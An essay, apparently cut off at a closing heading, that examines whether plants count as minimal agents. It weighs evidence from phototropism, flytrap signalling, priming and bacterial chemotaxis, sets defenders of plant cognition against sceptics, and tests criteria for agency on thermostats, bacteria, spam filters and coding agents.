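# Minimal agency in plants and the classification of AI tools

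## What plants do and what is in dispute

In philosophy, an agent is a system that acts, in the sense that a person acts when jumping off a wall but not when the wind blows them off it. Minimal agency is the least that a system must have or do to count as an agent, and it does not require consciousness or reflection. Philosophers and biologists disagree about what that minimum is, and plants are among the hardest cases. They grow towards light, fill their leaves with toxins when caterpillars feed on them, and develop different shapes in different soils. Some researchers describe this as action and choice. Others see only responses that evolution has fixed, like the number of petals on a flower.

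The question now applies to software too. Engineers distinguish narrow AI tools, which perform one bounded function on request, from agentic systems, which pursue an assigned outcome over many steps with limited supervision. A criterion for agency should be precise enough that one can check both a seedling and a program against it and get an answer.

### How a seedling bends towards light

The two sides agree on most of the physiology but dispute what to call responses such as phototropism, which is growth towards or away from light. Phototropism is a type of tropism, or growth whose direction depends on the direction of a stimulus such as light, gravity or water.

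In *Diethyl ether anesthesia inhibits phototropic response in Arabidopsis thaliana*, Hřivňacký, Rác and colleagues (2026) grew seedlings of thale cress, a small weed that is a standard laboratory species in plant biology. They kept the seedlings in the dark for five days and then shone dim blue light on them from one side. After eight hours the stems had bent about 50° towards the lamp. After two days they had bent about 90° and pointed roughly at it.

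*Plant movements* (Matton, Oskam and Pierik, 2026) reviews what happens in between. Light enters one side of the stem, scatters among the cells and the air spaces between them, and weakens as the tissue absorbs it, so the far side is dimmer than the near side even in such a thin stem. Phototropins, proteins that blue light switches on, become more active on the bright side. This difference leads other proteins, including PIN3, which carry the growth hormone auxin out of cells, to change position. Auxin then collects on the shaded side.

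On the shaded side of a stem, the hormone auxin causes cells to pump hydrogen ions into their walls. The acid activates proteins that loosen the walls, and the pressure of the water inside the cells stretches them. The shaded side lengthens faster than the lit side, so the stem curves towards the light. The cells keep their extra length, which is why only tissue that is still growing can move like this.

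Nobody has shown that the phototropins in this chain act directly on the PIN proteins, and plants that lack several PIN proteins still bend somewhat, so other routes must exist. But researchers can break the chain at a known point. When Hřivňacký and colleagues put seedlings in ether vapour, the stems grew a little but hardly bent. The phototropins still went through the chemical change that marks them as switched on, but PIN3 did not shift as usual, and far fewer seedlings developed the auxin gradient. Back in fresh air, the seedlings caught up with untreated ones within two days. A seedling can therefore detect light without growing towards it.

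Phototropism is under more than one control. In green seedlings other photoreceptors inhibit it, and Matton and colleagues describe how shade from neighbouring plants lifts this inhibition. The capacity to bend also varies with the plant's internal clock and peaks around the middle of the day. In a related response, the tip of a leaf detects the far-red light typical of crowded vegetation, and auxin travels from the tip to the base of the leaf stalk, where uneven growth raises the whole leaf. Biologists call this plasticity, the capacity of one genotype to develop or respond differently in different conditions. One camp takes it as a sign that the plant weighs several sources of information, while the other sees a mechanism with more parts. The experiments are compatible with both readings.

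### Signals without nerves

Growth is slow, but plants also have faster signals. One is the action potential, a brief all-or-nothing change in the voltage across a cell's membrane that spreads to other cells. Action potentials in animal nerves are produced by a rush of sodium, while those in plants generally start with calcium, and a wave of calcium inside the cells travels with the voltage change.

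The Venus flytrap is the most striking example. *The power of ionic movements in plants* (Hedrich and Kreuzer, 2025) explains that one touch of a trigger hair produces one action potential, and the trap stays open. A second touch within about thirty seconds shuts it. If the prey keeps struggling, the third to fifth action potentials start production of jasmonate, a hormone that induces digestive enzymes. A mutant named *dyscalculia* fires normal action potentials but does not snap shut, apparently because its cells fail to turn the calcium signal into a response. The two-touch rule is hard to describe without a word like "memory", although this memory is very small, holding one touch for about half a minute.

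Ordinary plants also send signals when injured. When an insect bites a thale cress leaf, damaged cells leak glutamate, which opens calcium channels in other cells. A slow electrical wave and a calcium wave spread through the plant, jasmonate levels rise, and the plant activates defences in places the insect has not reached. Exactly how the signals spread and trigger these distant responses is still partly unknown (*The cyclic nucleotide-gated channels CNGC2 and CNGC4 support systemic wound responses*, 2025).

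Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020) argue in *Debunking a myth* that the likeness between plant electrical signals and nerve impulses means very little. They give speeds of 0.04 to 0.6 metres per second for plant action potentials, compared with 0.5 to 100 for those in animals. The slow waves that follow wounding travel about a millimetre per second, and the tissue may need from ten minutes to several hours before it can produce another. On their account, these signals mostly regulate water, salts and other immediate physiological processes, and do not integrate information as a nervous system does. This is a fair reason to be wary of the word "neuron", but it does less to settle whether plants use information at all, since a slow signal can still carry some.

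Earlier threats also change how plants respond to later ones. *Induced resistance to herbivory and the intelligent plant* (Kessler and Mueller, 2024) describes priming, in which a first attack, or airborne chemicals from a damaged neighbour, prepares a plant to defend itself faster and more strongly against a later attack. A full defence takes a lot of resources, and a plant that launched one at every sign of danger would waste many of them on false alarms. Priming uses few resources if no attack follows. Its effects can be short-lived, as with a leftover build-up of hormones, or last longer through epigenetic changes, which alter the activity of genes without altering their sequence. Most of what biologists know about priming comes from annual plants and crops, and *From early defence priming to lasting memory* (2026) cautions that long-lived trees may not fit the same model.

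Kessler and Mueller distinguish two kinds of response. Some responses are fixed action patterns, which natural selection has fitted to what usually happens. Black mustard, for example, seems to have inherited a readiness for the order in which its common insect enemies tend to arrive. Other responses, such as priming, depend on what has happened to the individual plant. But evolution presumably built the capacity for priming too, so the phrase "only responds in ways that evolution has fixed" could mean either that evolution fixed the response or that it fixed the way in which responses change.

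The anatomy of plants is less disputed. Robinson, Draguhn and Taiz (2020), in *Plant "intelligence" changes nothing*, find no solid evidence that plants have neurons or anything equivalent to a brain. Baluška and Yokawa (2021), in *Anaesthetics and plants*, reply that nobody ever claimed plants had true neurons, only cells with some of the same properties. Plants also lack a central controller. Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, describes regulation as distributed across the whole organism through hormones, electrical signals and chemicals. If an agent needs one place where everything comes together, then plants are not agents. Anyone who rejects that requirement has to explain what makes an oak one agent and not a colony of branches.

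### Five questions that people run together

Much of the quarrel comes from sliding between claims of very different strength. It helps to put five questions to the same bending seedling.

Rosciglione defines plant behaviour as any measurable change in growth, movement, chemical release or similar that depends on environmental information and alters the plant's later interactions with its surroundings. The seedling easily meets this definition, but so would a thermostat if the definition were not restricted to plants. This suggests that behaviour in this sense is not enough to establish agency.

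A decision is a non-random selection between alternative courses of action, based on evaluating them using information. A seedling lit by a single lamp has no obvious alternative to evaluate, so it may not be making a decision. A root between two patches of soil is a better candidate for decision-making.

Learning requires that an individual's own past change how it responds. Priming in plants loosely meets this requirement, but psychologists usually want something more specific, such as associative learning, in which an individual comes to treat one stimulus as a sign of another because the two have occurred together.

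Whether a seedling pursues a goal depends heavily on the definition. In a weak sense, behaviour is goal-directed if it tends to reach the same outcome from different starting points and despite disturbances. A young stem that bends again after someone moves the lamp fits this definition well enough. Mallatt and colleagues borrow a definition from the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, who counts behaviour as goal-directed if an evolved, usually genetic, programme guides it towards an adaptive endpoint. By that definition the seedling has goals, but this is not evidence of a mind. Other authors require more than either definition does.

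Whether plants are conscious is a separate question from whether they are agents, though the two are easily confused. Consciousness in its most basic form means having any experience at all, however faint, and it matters here only where an argument about agency depends on it. *Plant cognition after Darwin* (Pecere, 2026) reports that some researchers have used anaesthetics to study plant sensation, since these drugs affect plants as well as animals. The ether experiment on seedlings shows why a plant's response to anaesthetics is weak evidence of sensation, since ether can stop a plant's movement by disturbing the transport of a hormone, whether or not the plant feels anything.

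Agency, cognition and consciousness are therefore three separate things. Agency concerns acting, cognition concerns taking in and using information, and consciousness concerns experience. Rosciglione shows how one can keep them apart. For minimal cognition Rosciglione asks for four things:

- integration of several signals according to context
- flexible selection among alternative responses
- use of information from beyond the immediate stimulus
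- adjustment of the whole organism that a simple stimulus-response description cannot adequately capture

None of these requires consciousness. Rosciglione defines agency as an organism's capacity to maintain its own organisation by interacting selectively with its environment. The main views differ on, among other points, whether something with no cognition could be an agent.

The botanist Anthony Trewavas, the best-known defender of plant intelligence, defines intelligence as adaptively variable behaviour during the lifetime of the individual. Sandford observes in *Seeing plants anew* that an organism without this would not survive. The definition therefore covers every living thing, and no experiment could show that a plant lacks intelligence under it. That may be fine as a starting point for research, but the definition is useless as a criterion, because a criterion must be something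 a system could fail.

A more general worry is that no single definition of "agent" is likely to be accepted in every field. The word came into biology from talk about humans and animals, as Sandford argues in *What's at Stake in Debates about Plant Agency?*, and law, politics and several other fields use it too. This worry seems justified, but one can still state a particular criterion and see which systems meet it.

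### From Darwin's root tip to "plant neurobiology"

The dispute predates the terms now used in it. In 1880 Charles Darwin and his son Francis published *The Power of Movement in Plants*. They had pressed, burnt and cut the tips of young roots and found that the part above the tip bent away from the injured side, so some influence must have passed upwards. They wrote that it was hardly an exaggeration to say that the tip "acts like the brain of one of the lower animals". Pecere points out that in the same closing pages they also wrote that plants have no nerves or central nervous system. They were comparing how the two function, since one part of the root senses and another moves. The comparison has long been quoted, often without the caveat.

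The 1973 bestseller *The Secret Life of Plants*, by Peter Tompkins and Christopher Bird, did the most to make the subject disreputable. It claimed that plants enjoy Beethoven and can read minds. When critics dismissed the mind-reading, two of its champions, a former CIA officer and an IBM researcher, answered that one had to develop empathy with plants to understand it. Sceptics could not refute a claim defended this way by repeating the experiment, because any failure could be blamed on their lack of empathy. According to Pecere, this episode left scientists with a lasting bias against research on plant cognition, even when the research is careful.

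The topic came back in the 2000s under the provocative name "plant neurobiology". A first symposium met in Florence in 2005, and a manifesto followed in a leading botanical journal in 2006. It cited long-distance electrical signals, chemicals familiar from animal nerves, and the transport of auxin in small membrane packets, which it likened to the transport of neurotransmitters. Thirty-six plant scientists soon signed a letter of protest. The new Society for Plant Neurobiology later became the Society of Plant Signaling and Behavior, a change that *Novel perspectives on plant behavior* attributes to persistent criticism from mainstream plant biologists. The programme survived and, as *Looking for keys in model organisms* (2026) recounts, became allied with research on basal cognition, which looks for simple forms of cognition across living things, including those without a nervous system.

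The critics' best argument concerned the brain metaphor. Lincoln Taiz and several co-authors objected that regulation happens all over the plant. One could call the whole plant a command centre, but then the comparison with a brain no longer helps anyone work out where to look. They also complained of anthropomorphism. Trewavas and the philosopher Paco Calvo replied that this complaint was circular because it assumes that learning and similar abilities belong to animals, which is the point in dispute. The objection to the metaphor and the charge of circularity both seem sound to a degree. The first counts against the metaphor, and the second shows that a definition alone cannot settle the dispute.

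Relations between the two camps have not improved. Trewavas (2025), in *Plant intelligence dux*, calls the opponents a "small group of highly conservative scientists". Nick (2025), in *Understanding otherness*, introduced a new round of papers from both camps and concluded that new experiments had clearly not enriched the debate over the previous four years. Both camps mostly argued about terms, tactics and who had misquoted whom. Nick suggested turning conditions for intelligence, such as learning from experience or anticipating future challenges, into tests that a plant might fail.

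### Five test cases

The same remedy suits agency. A criterion that sounds convincing for plants may give absurd results elsewhere, so it needs trying out on a range of systems. Five will do most of the work:

- A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a set value and turns on the heating when the gap grows too wide. This is feedback control at its simplest.
- A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in straight runs, which it breaks off with random tumbles. It tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, and so drifts towards the source. It is alive, and it is a single cell.
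- A pea plant has all the equipment described above. It was also the subject of a much-disputed experiment on learning by association.
- A spam filter gives each incoming email a score and moves the high scorers to a junk folder. Many filters acquire their scoring rule from past examples.
- A coding agent is a language model with access to a set of program files and the means to run them. Asked to fix a fault, it reads the files, edits them, runs the tests and tries something else if the tests fail.

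A spam filter and a coding agent both count as agents if the threshold for agency is low, such as responding to information in a way that serves some function. If the threshold is high, such as having conscious intentions or a living body to maintain, probably neither qualifies. In both cases the word would not distinguish them, even though a coding agent might delete a company's files and a spam filter can at worst lose an email.

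## The view that plants make decisions and are cognitive agents

Some researchers say that plants literally decide, remember and solve problems. The best known are Trewavas, Calvo, the philosophers Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Jonny Lee, and the ecologist Monica Gagliano, who led the pea experiment on learning by association. They agree that cognition is possible without a nervous system, but they differ a good deal on what it requires.

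In a 2014 book, Trewavas wrote that bluejoint, a wild grass, responds to combinations of growing conditions, "choosing light plus warm soil in preference to others". Segundo-Ortin (2025) quotes this line in *The Philosophy of Plant Cognition* as evidence that plants make flexible choices. In *Are plants cognitive?*, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo reply to the philosopher Fred Adams, who has compared plants to garage doors, and argue that plants are cognitive agents, and not only metaphorically. The capacity attributed to plants is usually called minimal cognition, which Lee describes in *What is cognitive about plant cognition* as "perhaps less complex but distinctly cognitive abilities".

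Gagliano (2014) goes furthest, writing in *In a green frame of mind* that it "need not be in question" that plants are cognitive organisms, and that researchers should ask how plants use their cognition. Gagliano draws on the biologist Humberto Maturana, who held that cognition is an organism's continuing interaction with its surroundings, organised so that further interaction is possible. On this view, a nervous system widens the range of interactions but does not create cognition. Gagliano also treats perception as a kind of action and concludes that all living organisms are "agents endowed with autonomy".

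No living thing could fail that standard, so it has the same defect as Trewavas's definition of intelligence. It may still be a good source of hypotheses. Gagliano suggests, for instance, that climbing plants might find supports by emitting clicks and detecting the echoes, but calls the idea highly speculative and experimentally unsupported. A usable criterion has to come from a narrower argument about decisions.

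### The argument from bacteria

Lee, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2023), in *Decision Making in Plants*, start from bacteria, which many biologists already describe as making decisions. Their argument has five premises:

1. An organism makes a decision when (i) it selects between alternative courses of action, and (ii) the selection is not random but rests on an evaluation of the alternatives in the light of information it has collected.
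2. Bacteria such as *E. coli* meet both conditions.
3. Bacteria have no central controller, so decisions do not require one.
4. Plants also select between ways of growing by collecting and evaluating information, and their control mechanisms are also spread through the organism.
5. Growth can be behaviour, so the fact that plants mostly grow while bacteria swim is no reason to treat them differently.

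Anyone who grants decisions to bacteria should therefore grant them to plants.

For the fourth premise, Lee and colleagues cite roots that favour some patches of soil over others, and dodder, a parasitic plant that grows towards tomato seedlings in preference to wheat. Their conclusion is conditional, and they acknowledge that a sceptic could resist it by denying that bacteria make decisions or by finding a non-arbitrary difference between bacteria and plants. Adams takes the first option, since he denies cognition to bacteria as well as plants, and the argument gives him no reason to change his mind.

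Lee and colleagues also point out that plants and animals both descend from cells that arose when bacteria and other microbes merged, and they think it highly unlikely that a lineage would discard a useful trait. I doubt this evolutionary argument adds much. Lineages lose useful traits when their way of life changes, as cave fish have lost their eyes, and becoming rooted in place is a large change, so the comparison between bacteria and plants has to rest on what they do now.

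### How a bacterium finds food

An *E. coli* cell swims with six to eight flagella, which are rigid, corkscrew-shaped filaments turned by rotary motors. When the flagella turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When they turn clockwise, they separate and the cell tumbles on the spot. (Lee and colleagues reverse the two directions, but their argument doesn't depend on this.) *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* reports that an average run lasts about a second and covers 35 micrometres, and that an average tumble lasts about a tenth of a second. In a thin liquid, the direction of each run differs from that of the previous one by an average of 68°.

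The cell can change how soon it tumbles, but it cannot steer towards food. A tumble leaves it pointing in a largely unpredictable direction, and even during a run, jostling by water molecules can turn it by as much as 90° in ten seconds. The cell is too small to detect, at the speed it swims, whether there is more food at one end of its body than at the other. Instead, it compares concentrations over time, as *Rhizobial Chemotaxis and Motility Systems at Work in the Soil* explains.

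*Escherichia coli Remodels the Chemotaxis Pathway for Swarming* describes the chain of signals. Receptors in the cell's membrane connect to an enzyme, CheA. When no food is present, CheA steadily attaches phosphate to itself and passes it on to a second protein, CheY. CheY carrying phosphate binds to the motor and makes it turn clockwise, which starts a tumble. Another enzyme, CheZ, soon removes the phosphate, which ends the tumble. When food molecules bind to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, so less CheY carries phosphate and the cell runs for longer.

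The cell's receptors also keep a chemical record of the recent past. Without it, the cell would make long runs wherever food was plentiful, even while swimming away from the best of it. One enzyme, CheR, adds methyl groups to the receptors, and another, CheB, removes them. The more methyl groups the receptors carry, the more active CheA is at any given level of food. CheA also activates CheB. So when food increases and CheA becomes less active, CheB slows down too, methyl groups build up, and CheA gradually returns to its usual level of activity.

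The tags change more slowly than the binding of food, so they reflect the concentration a few seconds ago, while the binding reflects the concentration now. The cell tumbles less and carries on if there is more food now than the tags have adjusted to, and tumbles sooner if there is less. If the concentration stays the same, the cell goes back to its ordinary rate of tumbling, however much food there is. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* calls this a short-term memory. *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis* reports that the system can respond to a change of about one part in a thousand in the share of occupied receptors. The same paper says that the proteins inside the cell "decide" the response, which shows how readily biologists use the word but doesn't settle whether they are right to use it.

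Whether *E. coli* meets the two-part definition depends mainly on whether it makes a selection. It certainly collects information, and its comparison between now and a few seconds ago amounts to a simple evaluation, since it separates getting better from getting worse. Lee and colleagues describe the bacterium as selecting between directions, which seems wrong, because it never compares two directions. It tries one and keeps to it for longer if things improve. Its real alternatives are to keep running or to tumble, and food only changes the odds of each, so the moment of each tumble is still a matter of chance. I think the second premise holds if "not random" means that information biases the outcome, but not if it means that information determines it.

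### Decisions without a brain

Lee and colleagues give the medicinal leech as a counterexample to the common objection that a decision needs a brain, or at least a central controller. A leech's choice between swimming and crawling emerges from the combined activity of 21 separate clusters of nerve cells between the "brains" at its head and tail, with no central part of the nervous system in control. Research on cats has also found that the mechanisms of decision are spread across several brain regions and are affected by chemical signals that diffuse widely through the brain. Lee and colleagues suspect that the idea of a central controller comes from conscious human deliberation, in which a single decider seems to be in charge.

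The leech is good evidence that decisions do not require a central controller, but all 21 of its clusters consist of nerve cells, so it does not show that decisions are possible without them. Bacteria have no nerve cells, but a sceptic who thinks decisions require them will not accept that bacteria make decisions.

Segundo Ortin's more general reply is that cognition doesn't necessarily require a brain just because scientists have mostly studied it in brains. Different materials can often perform the same function, and experiments are needed to find out whether that is true here. Plants might turn out to be capable of habituation, for example, but not of trace conditioning, in which an animal learns to link two stimuli separated in time. This argument seems right, but it shows only that the question is open.

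Segundo Ortin also points out that plants contain glutamate, dopamine, serotonin and other substances that act as neurotransmitters in animals, and mentions a proposal to define a nervous system by its function instead of its tissue. These points fit poorly with the general reply, because if cognition doesn't require a nervous system, it shouldn't matter much whether plants have something like one.

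The plant biologist Richard Firn raised a related objection in 2004, arguing that intelligence and behaviour belong to individuals and that the concept of an individual is not useful for plants. Segundo Ortin reads this as another demand for a brain. I think it is a separate worry about whether a plant is a single thing that could make decisions. Lee and colleagues offer a partial answer. When one part of a root system grows more, another part often grows less, which they take as a sign that the plant coordinates its growth as a whole and prioritises what it currently needs. But roots competing for a limited supply of sugar would show the same pattern, so the trade-off alone doesn't establish that anything is weighing one root against another.

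Minimal agency doesn't require consciousness, so the further objection that only conscious deliberation counts as deciding can be left aside here. Lee and colleagues answer that this objection would also rule out unconscious human decisions, which cognitive scientists routinely study.

### Whether growth is behaviour

One possible objection to the fifth premise is that a root which grows to the left has only developed in a certain way and has not done anything. Lee and colleagues first appeal to Levitis and colleagues, who in 2009 surveyed how biologists use the word "behaviour" and defined it as a whole organism's internally coordinated response to a stimulus. This definition does not mention movement, so an organism that stays put can still behave.

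However, the definition excludes responses "more easily understood as developmental changes". Most of the plant examples in *Decision Making in Plants* are changes in how roots or shoots grow, which botanists ordinarily call development. Lee and colleagues quote the exclusion in full but say that the definition "comfortably encompasses plants". The definition does cover the snap of a flytrap, but to apply it to root growth, one would first have to show that root growth is not more easily understood as development, which is close to the point in dispute.

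Their second answer is better. Even if behaviour requires movement, plants do move, as Darwin saw, but mostly by growing, and too slowly for people to notice without time-lapse photography. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a useful comparison. It is a single giant cell, a network of pulsing tubes that spreads out in search of food. Near an attractive substance the tubes pulse more strongly and the organism grows towards it, while near a repellent the pulsing weakens. In experiments adapted from research on human and animal choice, slime moulds preferred food with more calories and traded off food quality against exposure to danger. If growing towards one food source and not another can be behaviour in a slime mould, it is hard to see why it could never be behaviour in a root.

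Lee and colleagues don't count the plant equivalents of a knee-jerk reaction as behaviour, let alone as decisions. This is sensible, but it requires sorting reflexes from decisions case by case, and the seedling's bending toward a single lamp could well count as a reflex.

### A more cautious version

Rosciglione accepts much of the evidence but draws a weaker conclusion. On this view, plants lack intelligence in the strong sense, which involves the conscious, representational or deliberative problem-solving that people commonly attribute to animals. They may be called intelligent in the limited functional sense that they solve problems flexibly when more than one response is open to them. Cognition requires more, and a plant response is a candidate for minimal cognition only if it passes all four of Rosciglione's thresholds, including flexible selection between responses.

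These thresholds exclude many plant responses. Many plants flower only after a long spell of cold, so in some sense they retain a trace of the winter, but Rosciglione does not count this as cognition. The spread of wound signals integrates information across the plant, but that is not enough either. Defensive priming is compatible with a minimal kind of memory but does not establish cognition by itself. Roots that adjust their growth to their surroundings are only possible candidates until experiments show that they select flexibly among responses. A plant could fail all these tests and still be an agent by Rosciglione's definition of agency, which does not mention cognition.

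The hardest threshold to apply is the one that rules out anything a simple stimulus-response description can adequately capture, because it depends on what counts as adequate. For example, *Identification of the governing equation of stimulus-response data for run-and-tumble dynamics* notes that some models of *E. coli* signalling use as many as 158 differential equations, although one or two are often enough to describe the pathways that mainly govern the cell's movement. An equation that includes a memory of the last few seconds goes only slightly beyond a simple stimulus-response rule. The short description is adequate for a biologist interested in where the cell ends up, but not for one interested in its proteins.

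Many defenders of plant cognition rely on the broader idea that plants process information in complex ways. *Beyond the Mark of the Cognitive* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Shoot and colleagues in *Trends in Ecology & Evolution* as an example. It also cites a 2026 primer on plant cognition by Segundo-Ortin, Ponkshe, Lee and Calvo in *Philosophy Compass* to support the claim that plants behave flexibly in ways that researchers often take as a sign of cognition in mammals.

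The appeal to information is ambiguous because the word has several meanings. On one account, a state carries information when it reliably indicates something else, as smoke indicates fire. On another, information exists where the states of two systems vary together. A third account, from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, treats information as any difference that makes a difference. *Beyond the Mark of the Cognitive* finds it plausible that plants process information in all three senses, but argues that none of them is enough to show cognition. Philosophers also disagree about whether cognition requires information processing.

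The paper therefore proposes a more careful test of parity. The test starts with a capacity that everyone accepts as cognitive in animals and identifies what the best explanation of it relies on. If the best explanation of a plant's behaviour relies on the same kind of informational organisation, and that organisation plays the same role in the explanation, there is some support for attributing that capacity, and only that one, to the plant. The support disappears if a simpler account explains the plant's behaviour equally well without that organisation. This test is harder to pass than the one in the argument from bacteria, because it compares plants with an undisputed case.

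### Does the argument raise plants or lower the word?

Lee reports the complaint that people who call plants cognitive are misapplying the term or changing the subject. A thermostat helps test whether the same is true of "decision". It has two options, heating on or off, and selects between them non-randomly by measuring the temperature and comparing it with a standard. Only the word "organism" clearly excludes it from the first premise. Lee and colleagues argue that their concept of a decision is not trivial because it requires identifiable control mechanisms that measure and evaluate conditions, but a thermostat is little more than such a mechanism.

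They could give a better reply using an idea they take from William Bechtel and Leonardo Bich. An organism evaluates its conditions against what it needs to stay alive, whereas a thermostat's standard comes from whoever set the dial. The difference is real, but this reply depends on self-maintenance, so anyone who relies on it has largely given up the claim that selecting and evaluating are enough.

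The argument does use "decide" in a somewhat weaker sense than ordinary speech does. Someone who decides between two jobs has compared the jobs, whereas *E. coli* compares only the present with the recent past. Plants may be better candidates than bacteria. Lee and colleagues describe roots whose growth depends on the combination of where the nutrients are and whether a competitor is near, which looks more like weighing things up than anything a swimming bacterium does.

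However, the evidence about mechanisms is stronger for the bacterium than for plants. In *E. coli*, biologists can name the molecules that record the past and the protein that carries the result to the motor. Lee and colleagues concede that the mechanisms in plants are less certain and vary more between species. They infer that a plant has evaluated its options mostly from its growing where growth was useful, but natural selection could produce the same result with a fixed rule for each situation. Rosciglione asks anyone who speaks of decisions to specify the alternatives, the information available, the measure by which one option beats another, and a check against simpler explanations. For roots, the measure and the check are usually the difficult ones to specify.

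Lee and colleagues also defend the wider use of the word on practical grounds. They argue that if research on bacteria or plants leads to discoveries about decisions in humans and other animals, we should consider accepting that these organisms decide too. The shared vocabulary can be useful. Karban and Orrock (2018), for example, apply to plants a framework from human psychology and animal ecology that separates judgment from decision making, which helps biologists ask where natural selection may be shaping each. But so far, researchers have mostly applied ideas and methods from animal research to plants, rather than the reverse. Usefulness as a model is also weak evidence that an organism makes decisions, since a physiologist can learn about hearts by studying pumps.

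The definition has a more basic limitation when applied to agency. Under it, a decision is a selection between courses of *action*, and an agent is a system that acts. To show that a root decides, one must therefore first show that its growth is an action and not just something that happens to it. The comparison with bacteria and slime moulds makes it harder to dismiss growth merely because it is slow, but it does not show that a bacterium's swimming or a root's growth is action.

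## The view that plants respond without acting

Few sceptics discuss action directly. Most deny that plants think, choose or feel, and readers have to infer what this implies about agency. Their reasons differ. Adams thinks plants are too rigid to be cognitive and lack the right kind of internal states. Taiz, Mallatt and several other physiologists and neuroscientists accept that plants are flexible, but hold that physiology and inherited programmes explain what plants do. Gianoli (2025), in *Understanding Plant Abilities without Animal Metaphors*, objects mainly to vocabulary taken from animals.

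### The garage door

In *Cognition Wars* (2018), Adams compares an automatic garage door with plants whose leaves fold when the temperature drops and open again when it rises. The door responds to information about its surroundings, stopping when its sensor detects a large enough object in the way, but nobody supposes it knows that there is a car underneath. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo quote Adams's conclusion that "the plant thinks not, cognizes not (the same as the garage door)". A biologist who writes that a plant chooses must therefore mean something different from what we mean by saying that Anna chose water over beer. Adams objects to the word only when it is meant literally.

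The comparison is partly about rigidity, the idea that one trigger produces one fixed response. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo answer this with experiments in which several cues matter at once. In 2008, Li and Zhang grew thale cress in bottles with ordinary gel on top and salty gel below. The roots grew straight down at first, then curved back up towards the less salty gel. They began to turn before they touched the salty layer, which suggests that they were responding to a salt gradient as well as gravity.

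A plain garage door cannot combine cues like this, but a slightly better one could do something similar, such as closing at dusk unless something is in the way. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo concede that a high level of salt may simply override gravity, in which case, they write, the analogy between plant and animal behaviour would appear unjustified. To rule this out, experimenters need cases where the effect of one cue depends on the others in a way that no simple order of priority predicts. Gianoli similarly complains that researchers often speak of "integration" without stating what result would show its absence.

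Adams accepts that anticipating events would be the right kind of capacity for cognition. The leaves of *Lavatera cretica*, a type of mallow, turn during the night to face where the sun will rise, and they keep doing so for several days without any sun to follow. Adams argues that whether this is cognitive depends on the mechanism, because cognitive anticipation involves representations of the future. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo object that this confuses the question of whether plants anticipate with the question of how they do it.

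The objection is fair, but a heating timer also comes on before the household wakes up, and people don't credit it with foresight. The mallow differs in that it seems to retain the direction from earlier days, whereas somebody has to set the timer. The mallow is therefore a better example of agency than the folding leaves, though a much weaker one than Anna.

Both sides also argue from what plants need. Segundo-Ortin quotes the philosopher Patricia Churchland: "If you root yourself in the ground, you can afford to be stupid". But Segundo-Ortin and Calvo argue that plants must anticipate, because their growth is slow and sometimes irreversible, which makes mistakes damaging. Neither argument is strong, because an organism can lack a capacity it needs or have one it doesn't need.

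### Physiology and inherited programmes

The physiologists' case is harder to answer with examples of flexible behaviour. Taiz et al. (2019) describe the evidence for consciousness, cognition, intentionality and pain in plants as highly problematical. Robinson and colleagues think the phrase "ecological strategy" has caused some of the confusion. Ecologists use it as shorthand for adaptive behaviour shaped by natural selection, not to mean that a plant has considered its options. Robinson and colleagues accept that plants are intelligent only in the loose sense that phones are "smart".

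Social amoebas and human cancer cells can find their way through mazes to the source of an attractive chemical. Mallatt and colleagues cite experiments by Tweedy and others that explain this without planning, a good example of the kind of explanation they prefer. The cells break down the chemical around them as they go, which lowers its concentration ahead of them and creates a gradient that they follow around corners towards the source. Although this behaviour looks like planning, it requires only receptors, breakdown of the chemical and a rule for moving.

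Adams says plants are hardwired, but these sceptics don't need that claim. In *Plant sentience*, Mallatt, Robinson and colleagues (2023) call the choice between hardwired and sentient a false dichotomy. The 2020 paper makes the same point about single cells, whose physiology is plastic enough to produce complex behaviour without consciousness. So the salt experiment, which is a problem for Adams, doesn't count against the sceptics' view. The sceptics also insist on the simplest adequate explanation and place the burden of proof on whoever makes the extraordinary claim.

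This is a sound rule for choosing between explanations, but finding a mechanism does not by itself show that nothing acted. A physiologist can trace how nerves and muscles lift a person's arm, but the person still raised it. An evolutionary origin doesn't rule out action either. Natural selection presumably explains why people get thirsty, but going to the kitchen for water is still an action. To conclude that plants only respond, one also has to claim that action requires something more and that plants lack it.

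The philosopher Birch compares plants to developing animals, which also develop differently in different conditions. People sometimes describe this animal development with words such as "decision" and "choice", but nobody takes it as evidence that a developing animal is sentient, and Birch asks for the same standard with plants. Birch is writing about sentience, but the comparison works at least as well for agency. Water fleas that develop in water carrying chemicals from predators can grow protective spines or helmets. This growth is useful, depends on information and varies with conditions, yet few people would call it something the flea *does*, as they would with swimming away.

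Defenders can reply that a water flea deals with the world both by growing and by swimming, and we call the swimming behaviour. A plant finds food and avoids danger mostly by growing, so its growth fills both roles. This reply is reasonable, but it assumes that a response's function for the organism determines whether it is an action, and sceptics can reject that assumption.

### Claims about consciousness only

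Many of the sceptics' arguments do not directly concern agency. Mallatt and colleagues (2020) examine twelve claims, all about plant consciousness. In replying to the claim about goal-directed behaviour, they even assume that plants have goals in Ernst Mayr's undemanding sense.

Their argument against a "brain" in the root tip is another example. In maize, growth pushes the entire population of cells out of the supposed command centre about every 4.7 hours. They conclude that no stable network capable of consciousness, feelings or volition could form there. This is strong evidence against a brain there, but not against the view that plants regulate themselves without a command centre. Volition would matter to agency only if every action required a conscious act of will.

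Robinson, Blatt and colleagues likewise deny that the published evidence shows plants to be sentient. Bennett (2023), in *Cognition is not evidence of sentience*, thinks the way plants process and combine information could perhaps count as cognition, but argues that no amount of it would be evidence of sentience. The word "cognition" may suit plants on some definitions, but ten Cate (2023), who studies animal behaviour, thinks that Segundo-Ortin and Calvo use it differently from most people who study animals, and that their usage implies more complexity than the evidence justifies.

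A person can also deny that plants choose while leaving room for a trace of experience. *Plant intelligence dux* discusses a 1908 line by the botanist MacDougal: "In no instance does the activity of the plant involve choice or decision". MacDougal went on to make an exception for "the most generalised form of consciousness".

### The demand for representation

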